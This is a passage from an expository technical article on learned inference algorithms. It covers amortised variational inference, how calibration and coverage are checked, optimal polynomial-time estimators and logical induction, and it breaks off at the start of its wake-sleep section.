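# Learned inference algorithms: wake-sleep, amortised variational inference and meta-learning as approximations to Bayesian inference

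## Exact Bayesian inference, its cost, and the idea of learning to infer

Bayesian inference is a way of reasoning from data back to the unknown causes that might have produced them. Bayes' rule gives a probability for every possible combination of causes, but computing these probabilities exactly takes too long in most sizeable models. A learned inference algorithm does most of the computation during training, when it fits a neural network or a simpler predictor to many examples of causes and the data they produce. The trained predictor then returns an approximate answer to a new query in one quick pass. Wake-sleep, amortised variational inference and meta-learning are families of such algorithms. They minimise different quantities in training, so they differ in how closely their answers approximate the exact one.

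### Bayes' rule and a two-cause alarm

Inference starts from a generative model, which Gershman and Beck (2017), in *Complex Probabilistic Inference*, describe as a recipe for producing data from hidden causes. The prior $P(z)$ gives the probability of each hidden state $z$ before any data arrive. The likelihood $P(x\mid z)$ gives the probability of the data $x$ if $z$ is the true state. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the probability of each hidden state once the data are in:

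$$P(z\mid x)=\frac{P(x\mid z)\,P(z)}{P(x)},\qquad P(x)=\sum_{z}P(x\mid z)\,P(z).$$

Suppose an alarm has two possible causes, A and B, each present with probability 0.1 independently of the other, and it sounds if and only if at least one is present. The prior probabilities are 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for A alone, 0.09 for B alone, 0.01 for both and 0.81 for neither. If the alarm sounds, the likelihood is 0 for "neither" and 1 for every other state, so $P(x)$ is 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.19. Dividing the prior probabilities of those three states by $P(x)$ gives posterior probabilities of 9/19 for A alone, 9/19 for B alone and 1/19 for both.

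A and B were independent before the alarm but are dependent given that it rang. Each now has a posterior probability of 10/19, about 0.53. If an inspector finds that A is present, the probability of B falls back to 0.1, because A already explains the alarm. If the inspector finds that A is absent, B must be present.

Often the causes matter less than what will happen next. Suppose a second sensor lights up with probability 0.8 when A is present and never otherwise. After the alarm, the probability that the sensor lights up is 0.8 × 10/19 = 8/19, or about 0.42, compared with 0.08 before. Averaging the predictions for the next observation over the posterior in this way gives the posterior predictive distribution.

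### Two directions of error

The alarm example has only four hidden states, so it needs no approximation, but it is small enough to show what approximations do. A common simplification treats the hidden variables as independent given the data. Here that means choosing a probability $a$ for A and $b$ for B, and multiplying to get the joint probabilities. No choice of $a$ and $b$ reproduces the exact posterior, and the closest choice depends on the measure of distance.

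The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which changes when its two arguments trade places. With $p$ for the exact posterior and $q$ for the approximation, the forward and the reverse KL are

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_z p(z)\log\frac{p(z)}{q(z)},\qquad \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_z q(z)\log\frac{q(z)}{p(z)}.$$

The forward KL is an average under $p$ and is infinite if $q$ gives zero probability to anything possible under $p$. The reverse KL is an average under $q$ and is infinite if $q$ gives positive probability to anything impossible under $p$. Both are measured in nats when the logarithms are natural.

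Among factorised distributions, the one with the lowest forward KL gives each cause its correct individual probability, so $a=b=10/19$ and the divergence is 0.52 nats. Because this distribution treats the causes as independent, it assigns a probability of 0.22 to "neither", which is impossible once the alarm has sounded, and 0.28 to "both", more than five times the correct value.

The reverse KL is infinite if the approximation puts any probability on "neither". Avoiding this requires $(1-a)(1-b)=0$, so the approximation must treat one of the causes as certain. If that cause is A, the best value for $b$ is 0.1, the probability of B once A is known to be present, and the divergence is $\log(19/10)$, or 0.64 nats. Making B certain and setting $a$ to 0.1 gives the same divergence. Nothing in the data favours either solution, so which one an optimiser reaches would depend on where it starts.

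| Hidden state | Exact posterior | Best factorised fit, forward KL | Best factorised fit, reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| B alone | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Both | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.22 | 0 |

The values 0.52 and 0.64 can't be used to rank the two fits, since each fit is infinitely bad by the opposite measure. Which fit is better depends on its use. The reverse-KL fit would mislead someone deciding whether to check for B, because it gives B a probability of 0.1 when the right figure is 0.53. Someone who wants a single coherent explanation of the noise should not rely on the forward-KL fit, because more than a fifth of the states drawn from it explain nothing.

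Neither formula can be used directly, because both contain the posterior we are trying to avoid computing. Gershman and Beck explain that minimising the reverse KL is equivalent to maximising the evidence lower bound, which requires only the joint probability of causes and data, not the posterior. Variational inference, the family of methods that fits $q$ by optimisation, mostly minimises the reverse KL. The forward KL leads to a different method, expectation propagation.

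### Why exact inference is hard

The denominator of Bayes' rule, $P(x)$, takes the most computation because it is a sum over every hidden state. With $n$ causes that are each present or absent, there are $2^n$ joint states. The alarm example has 4, thirty causes have about a billion, and a hundred have more than $10^{30}$.

Some models permit exact inference without writing out the full sum. A Bayesian network represents a joint distribution as a product with one factor per variable, each conditional on that variable's "parents" in a graph. If the graph is a tree, or close to one, an algorithm can work through it in small pieces. Treewidth measures how far a graph is from being a tree. According to *Phase Transition of Tractability in Constraint Satisfaction and Bayesian Network Inference* (2012), inference is tractable as long as treewidth stays bounded, but time and memory grow exponentially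 with the size of the largest piece. This approach is unlikely to help with random graphs that have enough edges, because their treewidth almost surely grows in proportion to the number of variables.

Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in general networks is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for all networks would also give a fast method for every problem in the class NP, which includes thousands of search problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) summarises the reason: a Bayesian network can encode Boolean satisfiability, the question of whether some setting of true-or-false variables makes a logical formula true. In the encoding, a fair coin sets each of the formula's $n$ variables, and a node much like the alarm computes each OR, AND and NOT. The last node has a nonzero probability of being true exactly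 when the formula has a solution. That probability is the number of solutions divided by $2^n$, so exact inference can also count them. In *A randomized approximation algorithm for probabilistic inference on Bayesian belief networks*, Chavez and Cooper (1990) accordingly describe the problem as hard for #P, the class of counting problems, which complexity theorists believe to be much harder than NP.

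Dagum and Luby showed in 1993 that finding an approximate answer with a guaranteed margin of error is no easier in the worst case, although such an answer would satisfy most users. Huggins describes the two forms of guarantee they considered. An absolute approximation lies within $\varepsilon$ of the true probability $p$, where $\varepsilon$ must be below one half because otherwise the constant answer 0.5 would always qualify. A relative approximation lies between $p/(1+\varepsilon)$ and $p(1+\varepsilon)$. Finding either is NP-hard for a deterministic algorithm, and no randomised algorithm can do it reliably in polynomial time unless every problem in NP has an efficient randomised solution, which few theorists believe.

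Much of the difficulty comes from the certain or nearly certain links used to encode logical formulas. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian Inference*, showed that approximation is NP-hard even with a single observed variable when conditional probabilities may lie arbitrarily close to 0. But their randomised algorithm gives a relative approximation in polynomial time if, for each value of each variable, the ratio of its highest to its lowest probability across all settings of the parents never exceeds a polynomial in the size of the network. The alarm fails this condition because its probability of sounding ranges from 0 to 1 depending on its causes.

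Some sharper lower bounds assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that satisfiability takes exponential time. For example, *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models* (2012) used it to bound how the time needed for exact inference grows with treewidth. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reported that AI systems refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, so these bounds have lost that support, though NP-hardness still stands.

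### Methods that start afresh on each query

In practice people use approximations with no worst-case guarantee on running time. Importance sampling draws hidden states from a proposal distribution that is easy to sample from, and weights each draw by $P(x\mid z)P(z)$ divided by the probability of proposing it. If the proposal is the prior, 81% of the draws for the alarm are "neither" and get a weight of zero. If the causes were rarer, nearly all the draws would get a weight of zero.

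Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) takes a random walk through the hidden states, built so that the share of time it spends in each state approaches that state's posterior probability. Gibbs sampling, a common version, redraws one variable at a time while holding the others fixed. In the alarm example, it can get from "A alone" to "B alone" only through "both", because it cannot change two variables at once and the alarm rules out "neither". When A is present, a redraw of B switches B on only one time in ten. If each cause had a prior probability of 0.001, this would happen only one time in a thousand, and the walk would stay on one explanation for long stretches. *DELTA-AI* (Falet, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes this as the general weakness of local exploration, which converges too slowly to be useful when the likely states fall into well-separated groups that nobody knows in advance.

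Given enough samples, both methods approach the exact posterior, but they start from scratch with every query. Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, call such algorithms memoryless and put almost all widely used inference algorithms in this class. A memoryless algorithm repeats the whole computation when it is given the same query again.

### Amortisation

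Amortising inference means doing much of the computation once, during training, so that each later inference needs little. The term goes back to *Learning Stochastic Inverses* (Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman, 2013), which starts from a puzzle about perception. People recognise a word or a scene within a few hundred milliseconds, yet probabilistic inference in complex models, which often describes their perception well, is slow. The paper's answer is that people and robots face many similar inference problems and need not solve each from scratch.

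Their method learns to run a Bayesian network backwards. It reorders the variables so that the observations come first and each hidden variable depends only on observations and on hidden variables already drawn, then estimates each backward conditional probability from samples. For the alarm, one would run the model forward 10,000 times and look at the roughly 1,900 runs in which the alarm sounds. A is present in about 10/19 of them, and B is present in about a tenth of the runs with A and all of the runs without it. To answer a query, the method draws A from its frequency and then B from its frequency given that value of A. This gives the exact posterior of 9/19 for A alone, 9/19 for B alone and 1/19 for both, which the factorised fits could not reach because they could not let B depend on A.

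Stuhlmüller and colleagues proved that such frequencies converge to the true backward conditionals as the number of forward samples grows. They also proved that samples from the posteriors of earlier queries work just as well, wherever those posteriors give the relevant inputs positive probability. Because a backward conditional does not change from one query to the next, computation done for one set of observations can be reused for others.

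Tables of frequencies fill up slowly, though, since every combination of inputs needs its own count. A predictor that generalises, such as logistic regression, needs fewer samples but in general cannot represent the posterior exactly. In an experiment on a network of 12 variables, logistic regression with interaction terms gave clearly better results after training on few samples, but the plain frequency count eventually overtook it. Neural networks have the same trade-off between generalising from few samples and being accurate after many, but it is milder because a larger network can represent more functions.

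The learned conditionals are biased until the estimates converge, so the 2013 method uses them as proposals in an MCMC sampler, whose accept-or-reject step corrects the bias. On a network of 120 variables, proposals that redrew up to 20 variables at once did worse than Gibbs sampling after short training but converged faster after longer training. Across 216 networks from a 2008 inference competition, the learned proposals frequently helped, although nearly deterministic links made good training samples hard to get. Stuhlmüller and colleagues considered a modest amount of training realistic, about what five or ten earlier inferences would supply.

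Amortised inference was in use before it had that name. In 2001, Morris published a "recognition network", a single neural network that predicts the posterior probability of each hidden variable. Ritchie, Horsfall and Goodman, in *Deep Amortized Inference for Probabilistic Programs*, later applied the term to deep generative models as well, and extended the strategy to programs that can express any computable probability distribution.

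Gershman and Goodman looked for amortisation in people. They told 146 participants about a hierarchy of officers whom an enemy was trying to bribe. An officer defects with probability 0.7 if their superior does and 0.3 if not, and participants had to judge who had defected from what they knew about the others. One of the harder questions contained an easier one as a step. Among participants who saw the easier question first, applying Bayes' rule to their answer weakly predicted their answer to the harder one (a correlation of 0.28). Among those who saw the harder question first, there was no significant correlation. In a second experiment, with timed answers, people also answered faster when they had seen the easier question first. Both experiments concern the reuse of a particular stored answer, which is narrower than training a function to handle new queries.

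The trained function is what the word mostly refers to in machine learning. Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference*, draw the contrast with iterative methods, which optimise a separate approximation for each data point. Write $q_\lambda$ for an approximate posterior with parameters $\lambda$, and $D$ for whichever divergence one has chosen. An iterative method solves a new problem for each $x$, while an amortised method looks once for the weights $\phi$ of a function $f_\phi$ that maps any $x$ to suitable parameters:

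$$\lambda_x=\arg\min_\lambda D\big(q_\lambda,\,p(\cdot\mid x)\big)\qquad\text{against}\qquad \phi=\arg\min_\phi \mathbb{E}_x\Big[D\big(q_{f_\phi(x)},\,p(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Because the training objective is an expectation over $x$, one training run can serve many queries. If training takes a day and replaces a one-minute MCMC run per query with a pass that takes negligible time, it saves time overall after 1,440 queries. Falet and colleagues likewise find that learned samplers compare better with MCMC the more samples one needs. They note that the samplers' running time has a known bound, but warn that the samplers may miss whole groups of likely states. Also, because the objective is an average, errors can still be large on queries that were rare in training.

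Amortisation does not escape the hardness results either. If training and answering together took polynomial time and guaranteed an approximation for any network and any evidence, they would form the algorithm that Dagum and Luby's theorem makes so unlikely. A learned inference algorithm therefore has to accept some limitation, such as training for a very long time, working only on favourable models, or doing well on typical queries without a guarantee for each one. Whether its remaining error shrinks with more training, more computation on the query or more observed data must therefore be established separately for each method.

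## What a learned inference algorithm should satisfy

An inference algorithm is asymptotically exact if its answers converge to the exact posterior as some resource grows without bound. A claim of asymptotic exactness should specify the resource, which may be training (including the size of the network), computation on a single query, or the number of observations. Because these resources are finite in practice, five other properties also matter: a training objective that only the exact posterior minimises, calibration, coherence between answers to different queries, a way to estimate the error of a single answer, and good use of limited computation.

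### The training, query and data limits

Let $\delta(T,C,x_{1:n})$ be the distance between the exact posterior and the answer an algorithm gives after training effort $T$ and query computation $C$, when the data are the $n$ observations $x_{1:n}$. One suitable distance is total variation, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The three limits, each with the other two resources held fixed, are

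$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{training limit:}\quad & \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(T,C,x_{1:n})\big]\to 0 \ \text{ as } T\to\infty,\\
\text{query limit:}\quad & \delta(T,C,x_{1:n})\to 0 \ \text{ as } C\to\infty, \text{ for every } x_{1:n},\\
\text{data limit:}\quad & \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(T,C,x_{1:n})\big]\to 0 \ \text{ as } n\to\infty,
\end{aligned}
$$

where the expectations run over datasets drawn from the model. The same definitions work for the posterior predictive distribution.

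MCMC has the query limit, provided its random walk can reach every possible state, but it has no training limit because it isn't trained. A network with fixed weights that runs once per query has the training limit but not the query limit. If it is large enough and trained for long enough, it may approach the exact posterior. But once training stops, running it again on the same query returns the same answer, so more computation doesn't improve the result.

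The data limit is also separate from the other limits, as a coin example shows. Suppose every bias of the coin is equally likely beforehand and $k$ of the first $n$ flips are heads. The exact probability of heads on the next flip is $(k+1)/(n+2)$. The estimate $k/n$ is off by at most $1/(n+2)$, so it satisfies the data limit. But after a single flip that lands heads, it gives 1 instead of 2/3, and no training or extra computation can correct that error.

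The other two limits don't imply the data limit either. Importance sampling with 1,000 draws from the prior over the coin's bias does well after a few flips. After a million flips of a fair coin, the posterior has a standard deviation of 0.0005, and only about two of the 1,000 draws land within two standard deviations of its centre. The answer has become worse with more data, although more draws would always repair it. A network trained on sequences of up to 100 flips may also be exact on all of them and badly wrong on a sequence of 101, because its training objective never included one.

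An algorithm can also be exact in the query limit without being exact in the training limit. For example, a sampler that takes its proposals from a factorised network can converge to the exact posterior as it weights more draws. With only one draw, it returns the network's factorised answer, which no amount of training can make exact.

Statisticians often prove consistency, which is weaker than the data limit. An approximation is consistent if it concentrates around the true parameter as data accumulate. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *AIM*, proved this for a network that estimates how quickly patients move between stages of a disease. The exact posterior given their summary of the data concentrates on the true rates as the number of patients grows, and so does the approximation from a sufficiently accurate network. They assume this accuracy, so training still has to achieve it. A consistent approximation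 can also have an error that never shrinks. If the exact posterior is normal and an approximation always has the right centre but twice the standard deviation, both concentrate on the truth, yet the forward KL stays at 0.32 nats.

### An objective with the right minimum

A network has a training limit only if its objective is lowest at the exact posterior. Statisticians study such objectives as scoring rules, which assign a penalty to a distribution $q$ once the true value $z$ is known. A scoring rule is proper if, when $z$ is drawn from $p$, no $q$ has a lower expected penalty than $p$. It is strictly proper if every other $q$ has a higher one.

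The most common strictly proper rule is the log score, $-\log q(z\mid x)$. Averaged over hidden states and data drawn together from the generative model, it splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p(z,x)}\big[-\log q(z\mid x)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{p(x)}\big[H\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{p(x)}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

The first part, the average entropy of the exact posterior, does not depend on $q$. The second is the average forward KL, which is zero only if $q$ equals the exact posterior for essentially every $x$. The exact posterior is therefore the unique minimiser. We can compute the left-hand side from simulated pairs of causes and data, without knowing the posterior.

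Some natural-looking penalties lack this property. In the alarm example, cause A has probability 10/19 once the alarm has sounded. Suppose the penalty is the absolute difference between the reported probability and the truth, coded as 1 if A is present and 0 if not. The average penalty is 0.499 for reporting 10/19 but only 0.474 for reporting 1, so minimising it would train a network to report A as certain. Squaring the difference gives the Brier score, which is strictly proper. Its average is 0.249 for reporting 10/19 and 0.474 for reporting 1.

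Training with a strictly proper score can still fail to recover the exact posterior. Only the exact posterior minimises the expected score among all distributions, but a network restricted to factorised distributions can at best reach the factorised one with the lowest expected score. For the alarm example and the log score, this is the forward-KL fit, which has an error of 0.52 nats.

Training can also stall. *Mitigating Representation Gaps in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Auxiliary Supervision* (Olischläger, Jedhoff and colleagues, 2026) analyses networks in which one part compresses the data into a summary and another turns the summary into a distribution. If some components of the summary carry no information, the second part learns not to use them. The gradient that would make those components informative then vanishes, and the network keeps returning the prior for the parameters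 they should have described. Gradient descent leaves this state only slowly. Adding a loss that pushed the summary towards the posterior mean removed the problem in all but one of the paper's case studies.

### Calibration and how to check it

An algorithm is calibrated if, over many datasets simulated from the model, events it gives probability 0.7 happen 70% of the time. For a continuous parameter, this means that a 90% credible region, a set of values holding 90% of the approximate posterior, contains the true value in 90% of simulations.

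Exact inference has this property, but *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) warns that it generally holds only on average over the prior, not for any one parameter value. We also learn very little from a single trial, because even an exact 95% interval misses the true value one time in twenty.

Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, therefore proposed a check that uses many simulations and works for any algorithm that returns posterior samples:

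1. Draw a parameter value $\tilde\theta$ from the prior.
2. Simulate a dataset $y$ from the model with that value.
3. Run the algorithm on $y$ to get $L$ draws from its approximate posterior.
4. Count how many of the draws are smaller than $\tilde\theta$. This count, the rank, lies between 0 and $L$.
5. Repeat $N$ times and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the algorithm is exact, every rank is equally likely. Because $\tilde\theta$ and $y$ come from the joint distribution, $\tilde\theta$ is a draw from the exact posterior given $y$. Then $\tilde\theta$ and the algorithm's $L$ draws are $L+1$ independent draws from the same distribution, so $\tilde\theta$ is equally likely to take any position among them. With $L = 9$, each rank from 0 to 9 has probability 1/10.

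The shape of an uneven histogram helps identify the error. If the approximate posteriors are too narrow, $\tilde\theta$ often falls outside the range of the draws, so the ranks pile up at both ends in a U shape. Posteriors that are too wide produce a hump in the middle. If the draws are systematically too low, high ranks become too common. Successive MCMC draws resemble one another, which also produces spikes at the ends, so users have to thin the draws before computing ranks.

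Talts and colleagues suggest about 20 simulations per bar, so a histogram with 20 bars needs 400 inferences. At a minute each, MCMC would take nearly seven hours, while a trained network needs only 400 forward passes, so amortisation speeds up the check as well as the inference. The check tests only the computation, not whether the model fits the world, and Talts and colleagues stress that it guarantees nothing about any single observation.

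### A network that always returns the prior

A network that ignores its data and always returns the prior passes this check. In step 3, its $L$ draws come from the prior, and so does $\tilde\theta$, so all $L+1$ values are again independent draws from one distribution and the histogram is flat.

The alarm example shows how this can happen. The network gives A a probability of 0.1 whether or not the alarm sounds. The correct probabilities are 10/19 when it sounds, which happens 19% of the time, and 0 when it doesn't. These average to 0.1, so A is present in exactly a tenth of the cases in which the network gives 0.1, and the network is perfectly calibrated even though it has not learned to use the alarm.

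Many researchers took this to be an inherent blind spot of the method. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, showed that it comes from ranking the parameters alone. One can instead rank a quantity that depends on the data too, such as the likelihood. The value $\tilde\theta$ produced the data, so it usually explains them better than a random draw from the prior does, and its rank comes out too high. When the alarm sounds, for example, the true state has a likelihood of 1, but 81% of draws from the prior have a likelihood of 0. (Ties are common in discrete models like this one, and Modrák and colleagues break them at random.)

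They tested the idea on a model with two correlated unknown means and three observations. When an algorithm simply returned the prior, its parameter ranks looked even overall, because strong unevenness among datasets with high averages cancelled out the unevenness among those with low averages. The likelihood ranks revealed the problem after a handful of simulations. When the algorithm ignored only one of the three observations, it took about 20 simulations to detect the fault reliably. When it ignored one of twenty, the joint likelihood showed only a small discrepancy after 1,000 simulations, but the likelihood of the missing observation alone revealed the fault fairly quickly.

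In principle, a single data-dependent quantity can expose any error in the approximate posterior. Modrák and colleagues proved that the ratio of the exact to the approximate posterior density passes the calibration check only if the two densities agree almost everywhere. But computing this ratio requires the exact posterior, and many scientific simulators can generate data but cannot compute even the likelihood.

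The log score penalises the network that returns the prior. That network scores worse than the exact posterior by the average information that the data carry about the causes, which is 0.49 nats per query for the alarm. The lowest attainable log score is the average entropy of the exact posterior, which is usually unknown, so the score alone provides no absolute benchmark. Calibration has a known target but does not detect uninformative answers, so the two checks complement each other.

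### Coverage failures in practice

In *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?* (2021), Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues tested the calibration of methods that scientists use to fit simulators. They measured expected coverage, the fraction of simulated datasets for which a credible region contains the true parameters. They consider too little coverage much worse than too much, because a region that is too small can rule out the true value of a physical constant, whereas one that is too large only fails to rule out some wrong values. Common measures of distance from the exact posterior do not distinguish these two errors. In one of their illustrations, a classifier could distinguish an overconfident approximation from the exact posterior exactly as well as it could distinguish an overcautious one.

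The benchmarks were seven simulators, including models of an epidemic, a queue, a predator-prey system and the gravitational waves from colliding black holes. Training budgets ranged from 1,024 to 131,072 simulations, and credibility levels from 5% to 95%. For each budget, the team trained five copies of each amortised network and tested them on at least 5,000 fresh simulations. For methods that fit one dataset at a time, the team repeated the fitting for each of 300 datasets. Evaluating an amortised method took about 200 days of processor time on average, compared with 2,800 for the others.

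Every method was overconfident on at least one problem, including neural posterior estimation, which trains a flexible network on the log score, a loss whose ideal minimum is the exact posterior. The failures tended to be worse with small budgets and with methods that fit one dataset at a time, but large budgets did not always prevent them. Averaging five separately trained networks consistently gave higher coverage than a typical single network, though some averages were still overconfident. The problems had at most three unknown parameters, and Hermans and colleagues expected similar or worse results with more.

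A simple partial remedy is to relabel the regions. If a network's nominal 95% regions contain the truth only 90% of the time, users can report wider regions whose measured coverage is 95%. Delaunoy (2024), in *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference*, developed two more ambitious remedies. The first, called balancing, adds a term to the training objective that favours cautious answers, and the resulting networks were often either close to calibrated or underconfident. The second uses Bayesian neural networks, which keep a distribution over their own weights and so can represent the uncertainty that comes from training on few simulations. Olischläger and colleagues point out that returning the prior, whatever the data, satisfies both coverage and balance perfectly, so neither can replace a proper score.

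More recent applications report milder errors. In *Modeling multi-agent motion dynamics in immersive rooms* (2025), a network's coverage was about right for most agents' sensing ranges but slightly too low for another set of parameters. *Program Synthesis for Simulation-Based Inference* (2026) found slightly narrow intervals in 200 simulated tests on a damped oscillator. Each result concerns a single simulator, so they show that intervals can be nearly calibrated, but not that users can assume they will be.

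### Coherence across queries

Exact answers to different queries are conditional probabilities of the same joint distribution, so they must be consistent with each other. After the alarm, the probability of A times the probability of B given A is 10/19 × 1/10 = 1/19, and the probability of B times the probability of A given B must give the same product. Suppose a network outputs 0.5 for A, 0.1 for B given A, 0.4 for B and 0.3 for A given B. The probability of both causes is then 0.05 when computed from the first two outputs and 0.12 when computed from the last two, so no joint distribution is consistent with all four, even though each looks reasonable alone.

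Coherence also restricts how predictions depend on the order of the data. Observations are exchangeable if the model gives every ordering of them the same probability, as with repeated flips of one coin, and predictions from them should then not depend on their order. Suppose a predictor starts with a 0.5 probability of heads and moves it a tenth of the way towards each new result, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. It gives heads a probability of 0.495 after heads then tails, and 0.505 after tails then heads. The exact answer under a uniform prior is 0.5 in both cases. Coherence also requires the current prediction to equal the expected value of the next one. This is called the martingale property, and researchers have tested for it in transformers.

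Some designs make the order of the data irrelevant. Zhu and Zhang feed their network counts of how many patients moved between each pair of stages, so reordering the patients does not change the input. They also proved that, once patients are grouped by their characteristics, these counts keep all the data's information about the rates.

Coherence is not evidence of accuracy, though. The network that always returns the prior is coherent, because its answers fit a joint distribution in which the causes and the alarm are independent. In the model's distribution, the alarm depends on the causes.

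### Estimating the error of one answer

The checks so far average over simulated datasets, but a user typically has one real dataset and wants to know how far off the answer for that dataset is. Samplers give partial evidence about this error. In importance sampling, if a few draws hold most of the total weight, the estimate may be unreliable. MCMC has many diagnostics, but Hermans and colleagues note that none can establish convergence with certainty.

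A single pass through a network gives no such evidence unless someone adds a separate check. One check tests whether the prior times the likelihood, divided by the network's posterior, is the same for all hidden states, as Bayes' rule requires. Self-consistency losses are based on this idea. Another check runs simulation-based calibration around the observed data. Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues proposed this in *Posterior SBC* (2025) because a check based on the prior covers parameter values that the data may already have made implausible. One of their three case studies was a neuroscience model with an amortised network. Their check needs further inferences on simulated data for each real dataset, which takes up some of the time that amortisation saved.

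### Good use of limited computation

An algorithm with little time cannot always be exact, but one can ask whether anything else would do better with the same time. Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, made this precise for questions whose answers are fixed but hard to compute. Kosoy's example is whether the number 7,614,829 on a licence plate is prime. Someone who knows how common primes of that size are, and sees that the number is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, can put the probability between a fifth and a quarter. (It is in fact 271 × 28,099.)

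In the formal version, questions $x$ come from a distribution $\mathcal D^k$, where $k$ sets their size, and $f(x)$ is the right answer. An estimator $P$ that runs in polynomial time is optimal if, for every other polynomial-time estimator $Q$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D^k}\big[(P(x)-f(x))^2\big]\le \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D^k}\big[(Q(x)-f(x))^2\big]+\varepsilon(k),$$

where $\varepsilon(k)$ shrinks at a specified rate as $k$ grows. The penalty is the Brier score, and the outputs of optimal estimators behave much like probabilities. Under suitable conditions Kosoy proved that they are calibrated, that they add up for mutually exclusive events, and that two natural ways of defining a conditional probability agree. Any two optimal estimators for the same problem differ little on average.

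One of the existence proofs closely resembles amortised inference. It applies when an efficient program can generate questions together with estimates of their answers that are right on average. The estimator generates many such pairs, tries every program up to a certain length on them, picks the one with the smallest squared error and runs it on the new question. A generative model that is easy to simulate can produce such pairs. If $x$ is the data and the paired value is 1 when cause A is present and 0 when it is absent, the target $f(x)$ is exactly the posterior probability of A. Neural network training replaces the search through all programs with gradient descent, so the proof no longer applies.

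An optimal estimator can still be inaccurate. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert), the constant answer 0.5 is optimal for some yes-or-no questions, because no efficient method beats guessing. The guarantee is an average over questions, so it gives no bound for a particular one. Some problems also have no optimal estimator unless the algorithm may receive a short "advice" string for each problem size, and computing that string may take a great deal of computation or be impossible.

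*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) sets a different standard, for a reasoner that assigns probabilities to all sentences of a formal language and revises them each day as a slow theorem prover outputs the sentences it has proved. The reasoner's probabilities act as prices. If a sentence has a probability of 0.3, anyone can buy or sell for 30 cents a share that pays a dollar if the sentence is true. The reasoner satisfies the logical induction criterion if no trader with a polynomial-time strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

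This condition implies that the probability of each sentence converges, and that in the limit the probabilities are coherent and provable sentences get probability 1. If a probability didn't converge, a trader could keep buying when the price is low and selling when it is high, as the shorter account *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains. The reasoner also learns any pattern that an efficient trader could exploit, long before the theorem prover can settle the question. If nobody can efficiently predict distant digits of π, the reasoner learns to give about 10% to the claim that a given one is a 7.

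An algorithm that meets the criterion exists. It combines all efficient traders into a single trader, with a cap on each one's losses. On day $n$ it searches for prices at which this combined trader can gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars, whichever sentences turn out to be true. The combined trader's total gains therefore never exceed a dollar.

This provides something like the query limit. In a finite model, enough calculation will prove or refute the sentence "the posterior probability of A exceeds one half", so a logical inductor eventually gives it a probability near 1 or 0, though this may take a long time. Garrabrant and colleagues list 12 properties that their algorithm satisfies, out of 17 that earlier writers had wanted from such a reasoner, but efficiency is not one of the 12. They describe the algorithm's convergence bounds as poor and the algorithm as impractical. It also cannot choose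 which questions to spend computation on, which is a large part of using computation well.

### What a limit is worth on a finite budget

Both criteria, like the training, query and data limits, constrain behaviour only in the long run. In *Limited agents need approximate induction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Manfred (2015) objects that such guarantees can be useless in practice. The example is Solomonoff induction, which predicts by averaging over all computer programs that reproduce the data so far. A version that tries as many programs as time allows approaches the ideal as computing power grows. But given 50 years of stock prices and today's largest supercomputer, it would run out of time before finding a single useful program. Manfred would rather judge a predictor by how it trades accuracy against the time and energy it uses. The coverage failures support this objection, since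 all the methods that Hermans and colleagues tested recover the exact posterior under ideal conditions, but users generally cannot tell whether those conditions hold.

If an algorithm does not converge to the exact posterior in the limit, extra resources may not improve its accuracy at all. Modrák and colleagues note that variational inference with a factorised approximation never recovers correlations, however long it runs. A factorised network trained on the log score likewise keeps its error on the alarm example, however long it trains.

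How much this matters depends on the available computing time and the question. Suppose the alternative to the factorised network is a sampler with time for only ten independent draws from the exact posterior. The sampler's estimate of the probability of A will typically be off by about 0.16, while the network gives exactly 10/19. For the probability that both causes are present, the sampler will typically be off by about 0.07 and the network by 0.22. With 1,000 draws, the sampler's typical errors fall to 0.016 and 0.007, but the network's error on the second question is still 0.22.

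## Wake-sleep: learning a model and its inverse in alternation

The alarm, coin and scientific simulator examples all came with a generative model. Often only data are available, such as thousands of images with no record of what produced them, and the model has to be learned too. Geoffrey Hinton, Peter Dayan, Brendan Frey and Radford Neal introduced wake-sleep for this purpose in 1995. It trains a generative model and an inference network side by side, and each supplies training examples for the other. The updates are simple and require little computation, but training minimises a different quantity for each network, so it is hard to say what the pair converges to.

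### The Helmholtz machine

The inventors called such a pair of networks a Helmholtz machine, after Hermann von Helmholtz, who had argued that perception relies on a generative model. Its units sit in layers, and the lowest layer holds the data. Each unit is on (1) or off (0) at random. If unit $j$ receives input from units $k$ with states $s_k$ through weights $w_{kj}$, and has a bias $b_j$, then

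$$P(s_j=1)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-b_j-\sum_k s_k w_{kj}\big)}.$$

The generative model and the inference network share the same units but have separate weights, and each runs in a single pass through the layers. To generate data, the machine samples the top layer from that layer's biases, then each lower layer given the one above. To infer hidden states, it starts from the data and samples each layer given the one below.

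Training alternates between two phases:

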